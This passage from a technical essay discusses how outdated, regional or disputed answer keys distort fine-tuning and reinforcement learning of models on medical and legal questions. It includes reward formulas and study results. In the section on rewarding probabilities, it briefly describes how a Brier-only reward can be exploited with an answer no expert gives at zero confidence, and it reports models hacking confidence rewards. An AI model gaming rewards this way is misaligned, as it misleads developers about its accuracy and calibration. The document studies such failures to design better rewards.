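The ranges are so far apart that an answer marked correct under one key is marked wrong under the other. Above 60 mg a day, the older rule gives about two and a half times the current figure for every patient, so its errors are consistently too high.

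Replacing 960 with 376 throughout would not solve the problem. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that some US states' guidelines still reflect the older schedule, so 960 may be the figure a clinician there needs. It is also the right figure for someone checking how a doctor applied the rule in 2018. A careful model might respond to the bare question by giving both numbers and asking which guideline applies. A verifier that checks for a single number would give that response no reward under either key. The question itself is at fault, and naming the guideline in it would make it answerable.

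### Judicial deference before and after June 2024

A similar example from law is the rule on how far US federal courts must defer to government agencies. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court held that courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to the agency's view.

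Suppose a question from 2023 asks whether a federal court must accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The answer key has yes, but the correct answer is now no, so Youden's J for this question is −1. The old rule appears in forty years of opinions, casebooks and examination guides, so a high initial p is plausible, though this is a guess about any particular model.

Searching for the word "Chevron" would find answers to review, but it would not show which ones need changing. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling into question earlier cases that had relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions, so the old answer to a question about whether one of those actions is lawful may still be correct. The ruling also interprets a federal statute on federal agencies, and state courts reviewing state agencies follow their own states' rules.

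A US court ruling generally applies to cases still pending, so *Loper Bright* governs a dispute over events in 2022 that reaches judgment in 2025. A new statute more often governs only later events. The correct answer therefore usually depends on the date of judgment if the question is about a ruling, and on the date of the events if it is about a statute.

China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, replaced nine statutes, including the Inheritance Law of 1985. Under the old law, a later handwritten will could not revoke a notarised one, but under the Code the most recent will prevails. The old rule still applies to the estate of someone who died in 2019. The national examinations used to train Unilaw-R1 date from 2015 to 2021, and most of those years were before the Code took effect. Many civil law answers stayed the same, so a developer can use the year of an examination to decide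 which questions to check, but not to tell which answers are wrong.

### A plaintiff who is 10% at fault

Other answers depend on the place. A plaintiff who loses $100,000 in an accident and is 10% at fault would recover $90,000 in New York but nothing in Maryland. New York follows pure comparative negligence, under which the court reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of the fault (section 1411 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules). Maryland follows contributory negligence, under which any fault by the plaintiff bars recovery, and its highest court declined to abandon that rule in *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013).

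In Florida, the answer can also depend on the date. The state followed pure comparative negligence until March 2023, when its legislature barred recovery in most negligence cases for plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault. The table gives the award in dollars for the original plaintiff and for one who is 60% at fault.

| Rule | Where | 10% at fault | 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative | New York, and Florida before the change | 90,000 | 40,000 |
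| Comparative with a 50% bar | Florida after the change | 90,000 | 0 |
| Contributory | Maryland | 0 | 0 |

Florida's reform changed the answer for the second plaintiff but not for the first. Deleting every Florida negligence question would therefore remove some whose answers are still correct, while a developer who checked only the 10% question would wrongly conclude that the key was still current.

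Most US states use some form of comparative negligence, so a model that isn't told the state will probably answer 90,000. If the question came from a Maryland examination, the keyed answer of zero would penalise that response every time. The model could learn to answer zero, which would be wrong in most of the country. Adding "in Maryland" to the question makes the reward correct and lets the model tell the cases apart. Questions from different places can also get mixed in medicine, as when a developer combines the US questions in MedQA with the Indian ones in MedMCQA.

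### What models do with a date, a place or a new guideline

Four studies from 2026 test what models have learned about revised or regional guidance and how they use text supplied in the prompt. None of the studies rewarded a model for outdated answers, so they provide evidence about models before such training but don't test the effect of an outdated reward.

Huang and colleagues come closest to training, because they tried to update a model. They took current NCCN recommendations that Qwen3-4B had rejected as incorrect, wrote patient cases around them, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the recommendations in four question formats. They also tried two methods that look up guidance and two that edit the model's stored facts. To measure progress, they built SEER-Bench, which contains 1,992 cancer staging cases whose answers experts had checked against the latest guidelines.

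On the lung cancer cases in SEER-Bench, accuracy rose from 44.8% to between 53.2% and 58.4%, depending on the question format. On the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, where most keyed answers are out of date, all eight updated versions scored lower than the original model, with 20.2% to 28.7% against 32.7%. This drop was not a general loss of ability, because the four SFT versions scored between 66.4% and 82.1% on MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions, up from 63.1%, and 92.2% of those questions still agreed with current guidance. SEER-Bench tests staging and MedGUIDE tests decisions about care, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Even so, a developer who used the old lung cancer questions to choose between these models would have kept the original instead of an updated version.

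Naming a year in the question does not reliably lead models to the answer that was correct in that year. Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. They then took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked models whether they agreed with a recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that understood the dates would switch its answer in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and three smaller models in none. In most cases, the answers switched back and forth in no clear order. Search tools gave limited help. The better of two raised GPT-5's accuracy on the historical questions from 37.7% to 51.9%.

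Accuracy on current recommendations also declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent advice appears less often in the training text. If so, correcting an answer key may help least with the newest recommendations, because they are the least likely to appear in the rollouts. SFT of the kind Huang and colleagues used could introduce them before reinforcement learning.

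A developer could instead give the model the relevant guideline along with the question. Zeng and colleagues tested this by showing 14 models the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asking them for a current recommendation. Another model graded the responses.

| Model | Recognised the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Took in the whole change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
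| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

All the models detected changes far more often than they applied them in full. A typical failure was omitting a condition that limited who should receive a treatment. Two clinicians who reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses found a similar gap and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. Instructing the model to prioritize the updated evidence reduced the share of answers that retained outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that applied the change in full rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

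Outdated reference text can also make a model's answers worse. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses 630 patient scenarios written around changes in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Without any reference text, seven Gemini models followed the updated advice in 70.9% of scenarios on average. Giving them the revised edition raised this by 15.0 percentage points, while web search raised it by only 4.6. When given the superseded edition, every model followed the updated advice less often than it had with no reference text.

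The same team compared US and international editions of 82 topics and turned each of 731 differences into a pair of scenarios, one for each region. The models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions, even though the prompt named the region. On the international versions, they sometimes used local vocabulary, such as the British emergency number, but applied US thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. When the prompt included the matching edition, the gap shrank to 5.4 points. Gemini models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, and the researchers had checked the grading against physicians on a different set of scenarios. These figures are therefore less certain than the size of the test suggests.

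The result makes an American answer key that is not labelled as American more worrying for a developer outside the US. A model that already leans towards American practice will often give the answers in such a key, and GRPO will strengthen that leaning.

### Recording where and when an answer holds

To prevent these faults, a developer can treat each keyed answer as a statement about a particular rule. The methadone example then becomes two correct records.

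| Field | Current record | Older record |
|---|---|---|
| Question names | CDC guideline of 2022 | CDC guideline of 2016 |
| Keyed answer | 376 | 960 |
| Rule | Methadone factor 4.7 | Methadone factor 12 above 60 mg a day |
| In force | Since 2022 | 2016 to 2022 |
| Jurisdiction | US federal guidance, with state rules to check | US federal guidance, with state rules to check |

The procedure has five steps.

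1. For every item, record the source, its version, the date it took effect, the jurisdiction and the specific rule on which the answer depends. A court ruling needs the name of the court, and a statute needs the article or section number.
2. State the date and place in the question itself. Information that sits only in the file helps the developer, but the model never sees it. In law, give the date on which the applicable rule depends, which may be the date of the events, of the filing or of the judgment.
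3. Index the items by rule, so that one change brings up every question that depends on it. Several questions may rest on the same threshold without mentioning the guideline by name.
4. Watch the sources. When one changes, suspend all the items that depend on the altered rule until someone has checked them. Training can continue without them, and a missing question does less harm than one that rewards the old answer.
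5. Work out the new answer, or retire the item. Keep the old record in either case, because it explains the results of earlier training runs.

How often an answer key needs checking depends on its source. According to Huang and colleagues, the NCCN issues four to six versions of its lung cancer guideline a year and one to three of its liver cancer guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice and found substantive clinical changes in 140 US topics, out of 354 in their collection. Most recommendations within those topics probably stayed the same, but after nine months a key built from the December edition would need checking in about two topics out of five.

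The fifth step also takes more work for some answers than for others. When a formula changes, someone updates the coefficient and a script recomputes every answer that depends on it. A formal encoding of a statute would allow something similar in law. When a prose recommendation changes, a language model can draft the new answer, but Zeng and colleagues found that even their strongest model missed part of the change in about a fifth of cases. An expert should compare the draft with both the old and new recommendations, paying particular attention to conditions and exceptions.

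Dates and versions matter for the adjudicated set too. If the training data contains the 2016 version of a guideline and the test contains the 2022 version, the test is easier than it appears because the two versions share most of their content. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by keeping all versions of a guideline in the same part when they divided their own data.

### Keeping an old item or deleting it

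When a rule changes, the developer can delete the old question or keep it with a date. Deletion is simpler, immediately stops the reward for the old answer, and makes sense when the model will advise only on current practice. But the model then gets no practice with old rules, which it needs to interpret past medical records or advise on a dispute that arose before a statute changed. Lawyers need superseded rules more often than doctors do, because courts still apply them to earlier events.

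A dated question is safe only if the model pays attention to the date, and Guan and colleagues' results suggest that most models will not do so at first. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the old one with probability p, whatever the year. If the training set contains only the old version, the earlier formulas show that large-group GRPO pushes the model towards the old answer with strength √(p(1 − p)), which also makes that answer more likely on questions about the present.

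If the training set also includes the same question with the current date and the current answer, the model gives that answer with probability 1 − p. GRPO therefore pushes towards it with strength √((1 − p)p), the same strength as its push towards the other answer. The two pushes cancel at every value of p, leaving only the part of the update that makes the model respond differently to the two dates. Using the date can raise the share of rollouts that earn the reward across the pair from half to all.

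SFT lacks this balance. If the model gives the old answer with probability p, the old question pushes it towards that answer with strength 1 − p and the current question pushes it away with strength p, so the net push towards the old answer is 1 − 2p. If the model ignores the dates and starts by giving the old answer 15% of the time, SFT on the pair would initially move it towards giving that answer half of the time.

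These calculations cover one pair of questions and have the same limits as the earlier ones. They support keeping an old item only alongside its current counterpart, in equal numbers. A few pairs in the adjudicated set, with rules that do not appear in training, would then show whether the model has learned to use dates or has only memorised which answer goes with which wording.

A third choice is to keep the question and attach the text of the rule. The reward then depends on applying a given text correctly, a skill that remains useful when the rule changes. The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that models could improve at this. They already succeed in more than half of cases, so many groups of rollouts should contain both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. An experiment would need to test whether the skill transfers to later guidelines. The verifier would also need to check conditions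 and exceptions, because a response can mention the new drug and still recommend it for the wrong patients.

### The objection to guidelines as ground truth

All of this assumes that the current guideline gives the right answer, which Kaul and Khurshid (2026) dispute in *Position*. They argue that medical AI relies too much on expert opinion and written syntheses, and too little on what happened to patients after treatment. Guidelines take years to write, and they simplify decisions so that people can follow them. Following a guideline may help protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not in itself show malpractice. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that grounding an answer in guidelines can produce reasoning that is defensible without being accurate.

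A published case describes an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium. She was taking diltiazem for her heart, furosemide to remove fluid, and several other medicines, and she often missed doses. The swelling was a side effect of the diltiazem, and the furosemide prescribed for it was making her potassium deficiency worse. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment succeeded. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. An answer key that treated the guideline-based plan as correct would reward OpenEvidence's answer but not the doctor's.

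Official drug labels have a similar weakness, because they record what a manufacturer may lawfully claim, and much accepted medical practice lies outside them. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question from a case report in which the drug ivacaftor had resolved a patient's pancreatitis, a use that the US label does not cover. They marked "effective, with low certainty" as correct. When a Gemini model checked the question against the label, it approved "ineffective" as the keyed answer. It chose the correct answer once it also had the case report.

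Asking clinicians to write the key may not avoid the problem. Kaul and Khurshid examined the grading criteria clinicians wrote for HealthBench Professional, a test based on real conversations with medical professionals. They traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual care, doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of these departures are poor care, and some are probably sensible adjustments to the patient.

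In a trial by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care physicians working without AI wrote plans that adhered to the reference recommendations in 50.5% of 200 scenarios, yet only 2.0% of their plans contained a major deviation such as an unsafe dose. Many plans lost marks for leaving out tests or referrals. The researchers acknowledge that this grading penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests, and that doctors with limited time often spread investigations over several visits. A score like this, used as a reward, would favour a model that orders everything in the reference recommendations at once.

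The objection does not provide a replacement key. Two case reports show that guideline-based answers can fail, but not how often, and one patient's recovery does not prove that another treatment would have done worse. Large sets of outcome records have the same problem, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment they did not receive. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing groups, but they measure average effects and seldom show which treatment is best for a particular 87-year-old with five prescriptions.

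A developer can reduce the problem by naming the guideline in the question. A reviewer can check the answer to "What does the 2022 guideline recommend for this patient?", and that answer stays correct even if the recommendation later proves harmful. The answer to "What is the best treatment?" depends on evidence about outcomes, so it should not be keyed from a guideline alone. The distinction is especially important for dated medical questions. When new evidence overturns a recommendation, the old treatment may never have been the best one, so a question about 2016 should ask what the guideline recommended then. The distinction matters less in law, because a statute in force settles what a plaintiff can recover even if another rule would be fairer.

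## Rewarding answers when experts disagree

Many doubtful questions become answerable once they state the relevant guideline, date and place. On others, experts with the same information still disagree, so any single keyed answer will contradict some of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such questions can teach a model how expert opinion is split, whereas the usual right-or-wrong reward teaches it to give the most popular answer every time.

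### Telling a dispute from a mistake

Two experts can give different answers because one of them made a mistake, because the question leaves out information they need, or because they disagree about medicine or law. A second round of answers usually shows which of these happened. The experts first answer independently, as in an audit, then read each other's answers and reasons, look up sources and answer again. The auditor should keep both sets of answers, because a junior doctor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded.

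| What the experts do | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One side withdraws after checking a source | A slip by an expert, or a wrong key | Correct whichever was wrong |
| They agree once someone supplies a missing fact | An underspecified question | Add the fact to the question |
| The same expert answers differently when shown the case again | Inconsistent judgement | Collect more answers |
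| Each side keeps its answer and can defend it | A contested item | Record the split |

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) describes a small version of this procedure. Four legal experts independently labelled three pilot decisions, met to resolve their disagreements and then revised their instructions. One revision defined more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about the instructions rather than the law.

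Two experts are too few to find most contested items. If a profession is split 60/40 on a question, two members chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so about half of such items would appear settled. Five experts would all agree only 9% of the time. Most developers couldn't afford five opinions on every question, but they can collect five on a random sample to estimate how many disputes a pair of experts misses.

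To summarise agreement over a whole set of questions, researchers use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers each predict that 80% of claims will succeed. Even if they assigned those predictions at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of claims. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Kappa measures how far to trust a set of labels, but the auditor needs the individual answers to identify the contested items.

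### How often experts disagree

Dermatologists who diagnose from photographs often disagree. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two dermatologists chosen at random picked the same primary diagnosis from about 420 conditions 58% of the time. Two panels of three agreed 71% of the time. A developer who replaced one panel with another would change almost three in ten of the answers in the key.

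*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of data and describes one case in which six dermatologists disagreed. Two put haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first. One named melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another ranked haemangioma, melanoma and a skin tag equally. The other two each chose a different harmless condition. Five of the six listed melanoma somewhere, but a key that stores only the leading diagnosis could omit it. When the team modelled the uncertainty in such rankings, the leading diagnosis was clearly unstable for at least a quarter of cases. The measured accuracy of one diagnostic model varied by up to 4 percentage points, depending on which plausible set of answers they scored it against.

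For *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of responses to health questions, physicians judged whether a response met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Because they accepted 77% of responses, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa works out at about 0.36. Most cases had only two graders, who would often have agreed by luck even on a case that divides the profession.

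Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. This may be because two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response describes the choice properly. The finding suggests that a developer should look for missing information before declaring an item contested. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying missing information would leave most disagreements in place.

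Doctors also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. When such pathologists disagree with each other, the cause may be inconsistent judgement rather than settled differences of opinion, and we can only tell which by asking each of them more than once.

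In a classic 1974 experiment, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 US federal judges identical reports on defendants. For one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. LegalOne's 10% margin around the actual sentence would cover only a small part of that range.

Research on the European Court of Human Rights focuses more on why legal experts disagree than on how often. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) notes that the court's judges come from 46 countries with different legal traditions, which may lead them to rule differently on the same facts. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) asked two legal experts to predict outcomes and mark the facts that supported their predictions. They agreed less on cases about the right to a fair trial, partly because the article covering that right has many sub-parts and they couldn't tell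 which one the applicant had invoked. Telling the experts which sub-part it was would remove that source of disagreement, but they could still disagree about how to interpret it.

But a legal question can have a settled answer even when the judges who decided it disagreed. Three justices dissented in *Loper Bright*, but the ruling binds every federal court, and lawyers on both sides can agree on what the rule now is. The disagreement matters if the question is how a court should decide a point that no ruling has settled.

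### What training does with a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of experts choose A and 40% choose B, and let a be the probability that the model answers A. Each time the question comes up in training, a program draws one expert at random and uses that expert's answer as the key.

By the earlier formula, SFT pushes the model towards A with strength 1 − a when the draw is A, and away from it with strength a when the draw is B. The average push towards A is

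0.6(1 − a) − 0.4a = 0.6 − a

This is positive when a is below 0.6 and negative when it is above, so the model settles at 60/40.

Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. An answer of A matches the sampled expert 60% of the time and an answer of B 40% of the time, so the average reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

The expected reward rises with a until a = 1, where the model always answers A and earns 0.60, compared with 0.52 for a model that reproduces the experts' split.

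Averaging the votes into the reward doesn't help. If A always earns 0.6 and B always earns 0.4, the average reward is the same as before. GRPO also removes the information about how close the vote was, because it rescales rewards within each group, so 0.6 and 0.4 produce exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. A 51/49 split would train the model as strongly as a unanimous vote. The table gives the average push towards A, calculated from the earlier formulas for a large group.

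| Current probability of A | SFT, sampled expert | GRPO, one sampled expert per group | GRPO, averaged votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.06 | +0.30 |

With either kind of GRPO reward, the best policy is always to answer A. In practice, training can still produce a model that answers B if A almost never appears in its rollouts.

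Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the SFT result holds for any number of options, so training on sampled labels has the same average objective as training on the full split. They tested both methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.019 for both methods and 0.070 for a classifier trained on majority votes. The program has to keep redrawing the sampled labels. When it kept each draw for 5, 10 or 50 passes through the data, the match to human opinion became steadily worse, because the classifier had time to learn each draw as if it were the only answer.

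Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found similar benefits on three image and text datasets. Training on the full split of annotators' labels reduced a standard measure of divergence between the model's predictions and that split by 32% on average, and accuracy was at least as high as with majority labels. Neither study used medical or legal questions or trained a model that reasons before it answers.

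The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the way people divide over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. It compared RLVR models with counterparts trained on human preferences. Where at least a third of the annotators held the minority view, the RLVR model came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample, which contained many items with little or no dispute, it came closer in 62%. The algebra would predict this pattern, but some of the RLVR models had learned by imitating a larger one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

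A model that keeps the 60/40 split still recommends only surgery to one patient and only medication to the next, so neither learns that surgeons are divided. The reward has to favour answers that state the disagreement.

### Choosing what to reward

A majority key is the simplest choice. It gives a clear reward, and it suits an examination or a service that must return one recommendation. But the majority on a small panel depends heavily on who sits on it. If a profession is split 60/40 between answers A and B, a panel of three experts drawn at random will have a majority for B 35% of the time, and GRPO will then train the model towards B as firmly as if everyone agreed.

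Accepting any defensible answer avoids penalising a response that many experts would give. A developer might accept an answer if at least two experts still supported it after the second round and could cite a source. If A and B are both accepted and every rollout gives one of them, GRPO makes no update from this question. The model then keeps whatever preference it had, which may be for the more dated treatment. On a four-option question, accepting two answers also raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 50%.

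A developer can reward the model for finding several acceptable answers at once. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three diagnoses per patient and rewarded it for each one on a list of accepted diagnoses. It averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for a model trained to give one diagnosis and sampled three times, and it needed 43% less text to produce them. But its first diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the other model, which matters if the user acts only on the first.

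Rubrics let experts reward a good account of the dispute. For the surgery question, the criteria might require the response to mention both treatments, say which patients would benefit from each and ask for a missing test result. The *HealthBench* figures give this approach some support, since physicians agreed about as often on medically ambiguous cases as on clear ones. But physicians still disagreed on more than one judgement in five. Each criterion is also a small answer key, and any vague wording will lead an automatic grader to produce false positives and false negatives.

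Dropping contested questions removes the bad rewards without further work. Training still changes how the model answers such questions, however, because the remaining ones all reward a single firm answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with right-or-wrong rewards on one set of questions, and its calibration error on six other sets rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A model trained only on settled questions may therefore answer contested ones with too much confidence.

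### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A developer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to match an expert's and reward it for being right about that. A scoring rule is called proper if the model scores best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. As a reward it becomes

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

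where the outcome is 1 if the answer matches the sampled expert and 0 if it doesn't. For answer A in the 60/40 case, the two most instructive probabilities work out as follows.

- Stating 0.6 earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the expert says A and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 when the expert says B. The average is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76.
- Stating 1.0 earns 1 when the expert says A and 0 when the expert says B. The average is 0.60.

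No other statement about A earns more than 0.76. But if the model can choose its answer as well as its confidence, it can give an answer that no expert would accept, state a probability of 0 and earn 1.00 every time.

Damani and colleagues solve this by adding a reward for correctness. An answer scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the reward is that score minus the squared difference between it and the model's stated confidence.

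| Response | Brier reward alone | Correctness reward minus squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| A, stated probability 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| A, stated probability 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B, stated probability 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| An answer no expert gives, stated probability 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the stated probability p is honest, the combined reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so it is highest for the answer most likely to match, stated with the right confidence. Some proper scoring rules don't work in this combination. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared difference, answering A with an honest probability of 0.6 would average −0.07, and the absurd answer at probability 0 would again score higher.

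Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The model was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% when trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but its calibration error was much lower, at 0.03 instead of 0.37. On the six other question sets, calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. Puri and colleagues later tried the same reward on their diagnosis data. The model's first answer was correct 55% of the time, compared with 50% after right-or-wrong training.

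These tests did not use sampled expert opinions. A stated 60% could also mean either that the experts are split 60/40 or that they all agree but the model is unsure what they think. To separate the two, the developer can ask a direct question such as "What share of specialists would recommend surgery?" The Brier reward alone is safe for this kind of question because the question fixes the claim and the model chooses only the number. Ni and colleagues found that, on the most divided items, a stated proportion was closer to the human split than repeated sampling was in 98% of comparisons, which supports asking directly.

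Another reward preserves the experts' split in the model's answers. It is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, minus the model's probability for the answer it chose. If the experts split 60/40 and the model gives A probability a, the average reward is 0.6 − a for A and 0.4 − (1 − a) for B. Both are zero at a = 0.6, so the reward favors neither answer there. *SanSi* (2026) describes a small decision model trained this way and shows that the average update follows the gradient of half the Brier score. The model's calibration error was lower than with supervised training in all three runs, at similar accuracy. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) objects that when the label is known, supervised training on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling. Reinforcement learning is then worth using mainly if the model has to reason in writing before it answers.

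Even when a reward is provably highest for a model that states its true confidence, training may not produce a model that does so. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models hacked their confidence rewards on practical datasets. Developers should check a model's stated probabilities against fresh expert answers, including on questions where the experts all agree.

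### Weighting experts by their reliability

Counting votes treats every expert as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates reliability from the answers alone.

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each expert gives each answer when A is presumed true, when B is, and so on.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the experts who seem reliable.
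4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority's answer. Suppose one expert who is right 90% of the time on two-answer questions chooses A, while two experts who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1)/(0.6/0.4)² = 4, so A has an 80% probability of being correct.

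Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, build such an estimate into supervised fine-tuning. Each annotator gets a reliability β between 0 and 1, which the program learns together with the model. If P is the model's probability for an answer and there are K options, the method assumes that the annotator gives that answer with probability

βP + (1 − β)/K

REALM therefore treats the annotator's label as partly informative and partly a random guess. Differentiating the logarithm of this formula shows that REALM shrinks the usual SFT push, 1 − P, by multiplying it by βP/(βP + (1 − β)/K). If the model gives a label on a four-option question a probability of 2%, ordinary SFT pushes towards that label with strength 0.98. REALM's push is 0.41 if β is 0.9 and 0.02 if β is 0.2.

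Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on crowd-sourced labels from pools that combined the least and most reliable workers. The 250-million-parameter model detected personal attacks with 93.5% accuracy using REALM, compared with 91.6% when the labels were combined by Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% when they were combined by majority vote. REALM did not help on emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality. The researchers also simulated three annotators for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. The same model scored 51.8% with REALM and 40.6% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, compared with 61.0% when trained on correct labels.

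These methods are better suited to careless annotators than to experts who disagree. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they aim to recover a single reference answer, not to model the range of opinion. In *HealthBench*, differences in how readily physicians accepted a response explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Although that figure measures leniency rather than accuracy, it gives little reason to expect that reweighting the physicians would settle their disagreements.

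A more serious objection is that a minority of specialists may be right. For example, ten general practitioners might still follow an old rule while two kidney specialists know why it fails. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority answer, so it would rate the specialists as unreliable on that topic, and later rounds may lower their weight further. REALM doesn't start from a fixed majority vote, but it discounts labels to which the model assigns a low probability, even from a trusted annotator. If the model had learned the old rule from its training text, REALM would therefore discount the specialists' correction. It is also unsafe to assume that ten doctors who trained from the same textbooks make independent errors.

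Developers can reduce this risk by recording each expert's specialty and estimating reliability separately for each field, as REALM's multi-task version allows. Before weighting the experts' answers, they should ask dissenting specialists for their evidence. A trial result that the majority had not read can settle the question in the second round without any estimate of reliability. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own field in the *HealthBench* data, but the data can't show how much specialty matters because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

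### Reporting the dispute or committing to an answer

The case for reporting a dispute is strongest when the person asking can act on it. A patient choosing between surgery and medication may care more about recovery time than the surgeons who disagree do. A client deciding whether to settle a lawsuit needs to know that the point of law is disputed, because a confident prediction of victory could lead to an expensive trial. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a doctor may suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone in a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. Listing both leads to blood and urine tests, which may show which one it is.

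The case for rewarding a model that commits to one answer is that people often have to act before the experts agree. A doctor treating a patient in shock has to choose one starting dose, and a judge has to impose one sentence. A response that lists every opinion leaves the hardest part, choosing between them, to a reader who may know less than the model. Rewarding doubt too generously can also teach a model to hedge on settled questions, where hedging makes the answer worse.

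The most popular answer may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a skin growth has a 60% chance of being a haemangioma and a 40% chance of being a melanoma, and that missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 0.4 × 50 = 20, and a biopsy has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A biopsy would be the better choice whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 2%. An answer key based on the majority diagnosis would reward the model for answering "haemangioma", but not for recommending a biopsy.

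Experts who disagree on what a growth is may agree on what to do next, so it can help to ask about the action instead of the diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues tested something similar by grouping 419 skin conditions into three levels of risk. The experts agreed more on average, but many cases remained uncertain.

The share of experts who favour a diagnosis can also differ from the probability that the patient has it. A model rewarded for predicting dermatologists' votes learns to repeat any mistake that most of them share. Where biopsy results exist, a developer can score the model's stated probabilities against those instead. However, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that agreement on tissue diagnoses in dermatology is also only moderate.

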